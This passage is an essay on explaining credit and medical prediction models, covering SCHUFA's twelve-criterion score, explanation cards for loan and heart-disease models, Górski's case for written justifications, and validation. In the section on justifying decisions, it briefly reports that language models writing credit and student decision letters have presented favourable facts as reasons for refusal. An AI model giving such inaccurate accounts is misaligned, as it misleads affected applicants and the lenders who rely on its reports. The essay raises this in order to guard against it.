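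The points don't show SCHUFA's policy choices either. SCHUFA cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its old bank score to about 20% because more people now shop online and use comparison sites. This may well be fairer, but a person who sees "117 points" can't tell that SCHUFA made this choice, or why.

Publishing the table has also made some people feel they have to avoid switching banks or phone companies to protect their scores, according to vzbv. The old score may have penalised switching too, but people couldn't see that it did.

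A readable score also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct a mistake. One man wanted SCHUFA to fix the recorded age of his address, which he could see was lowering his score. SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence and sent it in. It didn't tell him where the wrong date had come from.

It is unclear how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up. SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this, but Huertas gives no figures and advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for them.

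Some lenders apparently want more than a single score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by two German news organisations, which found that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Banks request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one replaces six older industry scores. An earlier heise online report, *NextGen Scoring*, had described a plan to replace more than 50 scores with one.

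*Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) seems right to defend the extra models, since a bank shouldn't judge a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 loan, and to object to hiding them from consumers. The extra models also suggest that lenders do lose some accuracy with twelve criteria when a lot of money is at stake.

Many refusals still don't involve the new score. SCHUFA reports that about a quarter of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, and it has given the rest until the end of 2028. A refused customer might therefore study her twelve criteria when the company had relied on an older score that she can't see. CK had a similar problem with her phone contract, when the agency showed her a very good score that didn't match the refusal.

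German law may close part of this gap. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. Before the rule took effect, vzbv was unsure whether it would reliably cover every outside credit score. In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was also considering how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its calculation (ntv, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, 2026).

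### Explanation cards

A lender or hospital that keeps a complex model can at least tell readers how far to trust an explanation of it. Günther and colleagues propose attaching an *explanation card* that states where the explanation holds and what readers shouldn't conclude from it. They want the provider to be responsible for preventing misreadings, since only the provider can test the model.

Their first card is for a loan applicant. They trained a model on old German loan data, in which the amounts are in Deutschmarks. In paraphrase, the applicant learns four things:

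- The bank refused her because she has no savings. To get the loan, she should open a savings account and put 100 DM in it.
- This will still work if she saves more than 100 DM, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- She shouldn't assume that it will work if other facts change. With a different job or another dependant, she might be refused again.
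- The bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice, if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

The first point is an ordinary counterfactual explanation, and the others come from examining the model. The model is a decision tree, which uses a series of tests to sort each applicant into one of its final groups. With 100 DM in savings, she would join a group whose tests show which changes would keep her in it.

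The warning about the checking account is especially useful, since few people would guess that opening one could get them refused a loan. She can't tell from the card whether the advice still holds if she turns 27 while she is saving, although the limit of 26.5 in the last point might make her wonder. Such limits were easy to find because the bank's model was a single tree. If the tree is small, the bank could also show it to her.

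The second card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for age may not show how a patient's predicted risk would change if he were older, because changing his age can also change the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise. Suppose the patient is 43 and the SHAP value for his age is −0.22, while for 53-year-olds it is about zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were ten years older. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom the same reasoning fails, because his predicted risk falls with age.

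To guard against this, the card starts with the patient's score and a description of the 50 patients most like him. In the published example they are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, among other limits. A chart for each feature then shows the SHAP values of all these patients. Finally, the software changes each patient's age, leaves his other features alone and calculates

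*c*ᵢ(*a*) = Φ(*x*ᵢ) + [ *f*(*x*ᵢ with age *a*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

Here Φ(*x*ᵢ) is the SHAP value of patient *i*'s actual age, and the bracketed term is the change in his score if his age were *a*. This gives one curve per patient, and the chart shows the highest and lowest values at each age as dotted lines.

In an additive model all the curves are the same, so the two lines coincide. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read off roughly how age affects the score for patients like this one. If they are far apart, she shouldn't use the SHAP values to predict the effect of a change in age. Either way, she can't apply the chart to patients outside the group or treat it as evidence about what causes heart disease.

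A hospital could do something similar for the heart failure sentence in far fewer words: "Without heart failure, this patient's score would be 30 points lower. In a patient without kidney disease, the difference would be only 10 points. These figures do not show what treatment would achieve."

Software can fill in cards from a template, so most of the work is designing and checking a new card for each method and each kind of reader. Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is fairly technical. A full version for the deterioration index at Stanford would need 31 charts, which might suit someone checking the model but not a nurse during a shift. The researchers haven't yet tested whether either card prevents misreadings, and we can't safely assume that they do, because many people misunderstood QCancer's percentages just after reading a note about them.

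### Justifying the decision

Górski thinks lawyers have been asking lenders for the wrong thing. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it afterwards. People need a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the result. He thinks technical explanations of models often offer something like a description of which neurons fired while the judge was thinking about the case.

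Górski also compares a credit agency's score to an expert witness's opinion. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a ruling just by noting that an expert gave an opinion. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should meet the same standard. Neither "Your score was too low" nor a list of weights would meet it.

He takes some of the content of a good justification from European data protection guidelines. The lender should tell the borrower which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile (including any statistics) and how the profile affected the decision. Article 18(3) of the EU's credit directive helps here by requiring a credit assessment to be based on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

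Under these rules, a lender that counts time at an address would have to argue that it is a relevant economic circumstance and that the assessment needs it. The man who asked about his flat could answer that he moved for a better-paid job, or that the lender already has his payslips. Giving him an attribution of 37% doesn't commit the lender to either argument.

Górski also reports that lawyers in earlier studies, including his own, found technical explanations alien and weren't sure what to make of them. This supports his view that such explanations suit developers better than the public, but it isn't evidence that borrowers would do better with justifications.

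A justification might have nothing to do with what the model did. Górski accepts that a judge's bias or intuition can influence a ruling without appearing in the written reasons. People tolerate this partly because a higher court can check whether the reasons support the result. No one checks a lender's letter this way unless the borrower complains, and an employee could easily write a sensible argument about the borrower's debts when the model had relied mostly on something else.

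Regulation B and the Court of Justice already require an account of what the lender actually did, so a justification has to provide that account as well as being a good argument.

The danger is greater if a language model writes the letter. Górski expects that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, but warns that these may be only "seemingly convincing". He is working on a layer of logical rules to keep the justifications consistent with how the scoring system works. Something like this will be necessary, because language models explaining credit and student decisions have already presented favourable facts as reasons for refusal.

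A lender could also run a simple check by changing each fact that the letter cites and scoring the applicant again. If removing her debts makes no difference to the score, the letter probably shouldn't blame her debts. (The check isn't perfect, because a fact can count and still make no difference when another fact has the same effect.)

Even an honest justification takes effort, because someone has to work out why each feature belongs in the model and someone has to read the borrower's reply. Justifying the features is manageable, since the lender does it once for each feature, but reading the replies could be expensive for a company that handles thousands of small applications a day.

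### Evidence that the model works

By contrast, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current methods can't reassure a doctor or patient that a particular prediction is right. One reason is what they call the interpretability gap. Explainability "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted in Günther and colleagues), and people tend to fill that gap with what they already believe. They would put rigorous validation first, meaning tests of how well the model performs, including on patients from other hospitals. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model.

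Doctors have long prescribed some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. The experiments with readers also support Ghassemi and her co-authors, since explanations added very little on average to the benefit of the AI's answer alone. Knowing that about one in five patients flagged at Stanford deteriorated would probably help a nurse more than a chart of what contributed to the flag.

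Good validation needs a lot of data, especially for small groups. If about 40% of patients with a certain score come back, a hospital needs about 370 patients with that score to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, according to the earlier formula for the margin of error. To do the same for patients over 85, it needs about 370 patients in that age group with that score, which might take a small hospital many years.

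Validation is also limited in lending, because a lender finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It can identify loans that defaulted, but its records contain little evidence of the mistake that worries a refused applicant, which is turning down someone who would have repaid.

If a lender tells her that its model is right 90% of the time, she can't tell whether she is one of the 10%, and she has no fact to correct or argument to dispute. So validation can't replace the explanation that US and EU law entitle her to. Ghassemi and her co-authors were writing about health care, where the patient and the hospital usually want the same thing from a prediction. Their position is much less attractive when the two sides disagree about the result.

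### Which proposals go together

Validation should accompany all the other options and should probably come first. A points table can be easy to read and still predict badly, and a lender should not justify a score that predicts badly.

A readable model also makes the other proposals easier to carry out. SCHUFA's model has only twelve criteria, so the company could give a proper reason for each, which it could not realistically do for 250. The model also hardly needs explanation cards, because its points add up in the same way for everyone. For example, a second card application lowers the score by 38 points for any applicant.

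The choice is hardest when a complex model predicts better than any readable one. Ghassemi and her co-authors' argument would then support using the complex model, and Rudin's proposed ban wouldn't apply. Rudin's milder rule is a good way to find out whether the complex model does predict better, because the developer would have to test both kinds of model and publish the difference. A hospital might reasonably accept a less readable model if it caught many more deteriorating patients. A lender would need a stronger reason, since it keeps most of the benefit while refused applicants bear much of the harm of not being able to follow the decision. If it does use a complex model, it should at least attach cards to its explanations and check its justifications against the model.

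The lender could put most of this on one page for the applicant who scored 35 points and needed 60. She would get the full points table with her own rows marked, the pass mark, a sentence on why each factor is there, the default rate among past borrowers just below the pass mark (if the lender has ever lent to any), and the name of someone who can correct a mistake. The nurse needs only the main contributing factors and the one-in-five figure on her screen, provided that someone else in the hospital has tested the index on the hospital's own patients.
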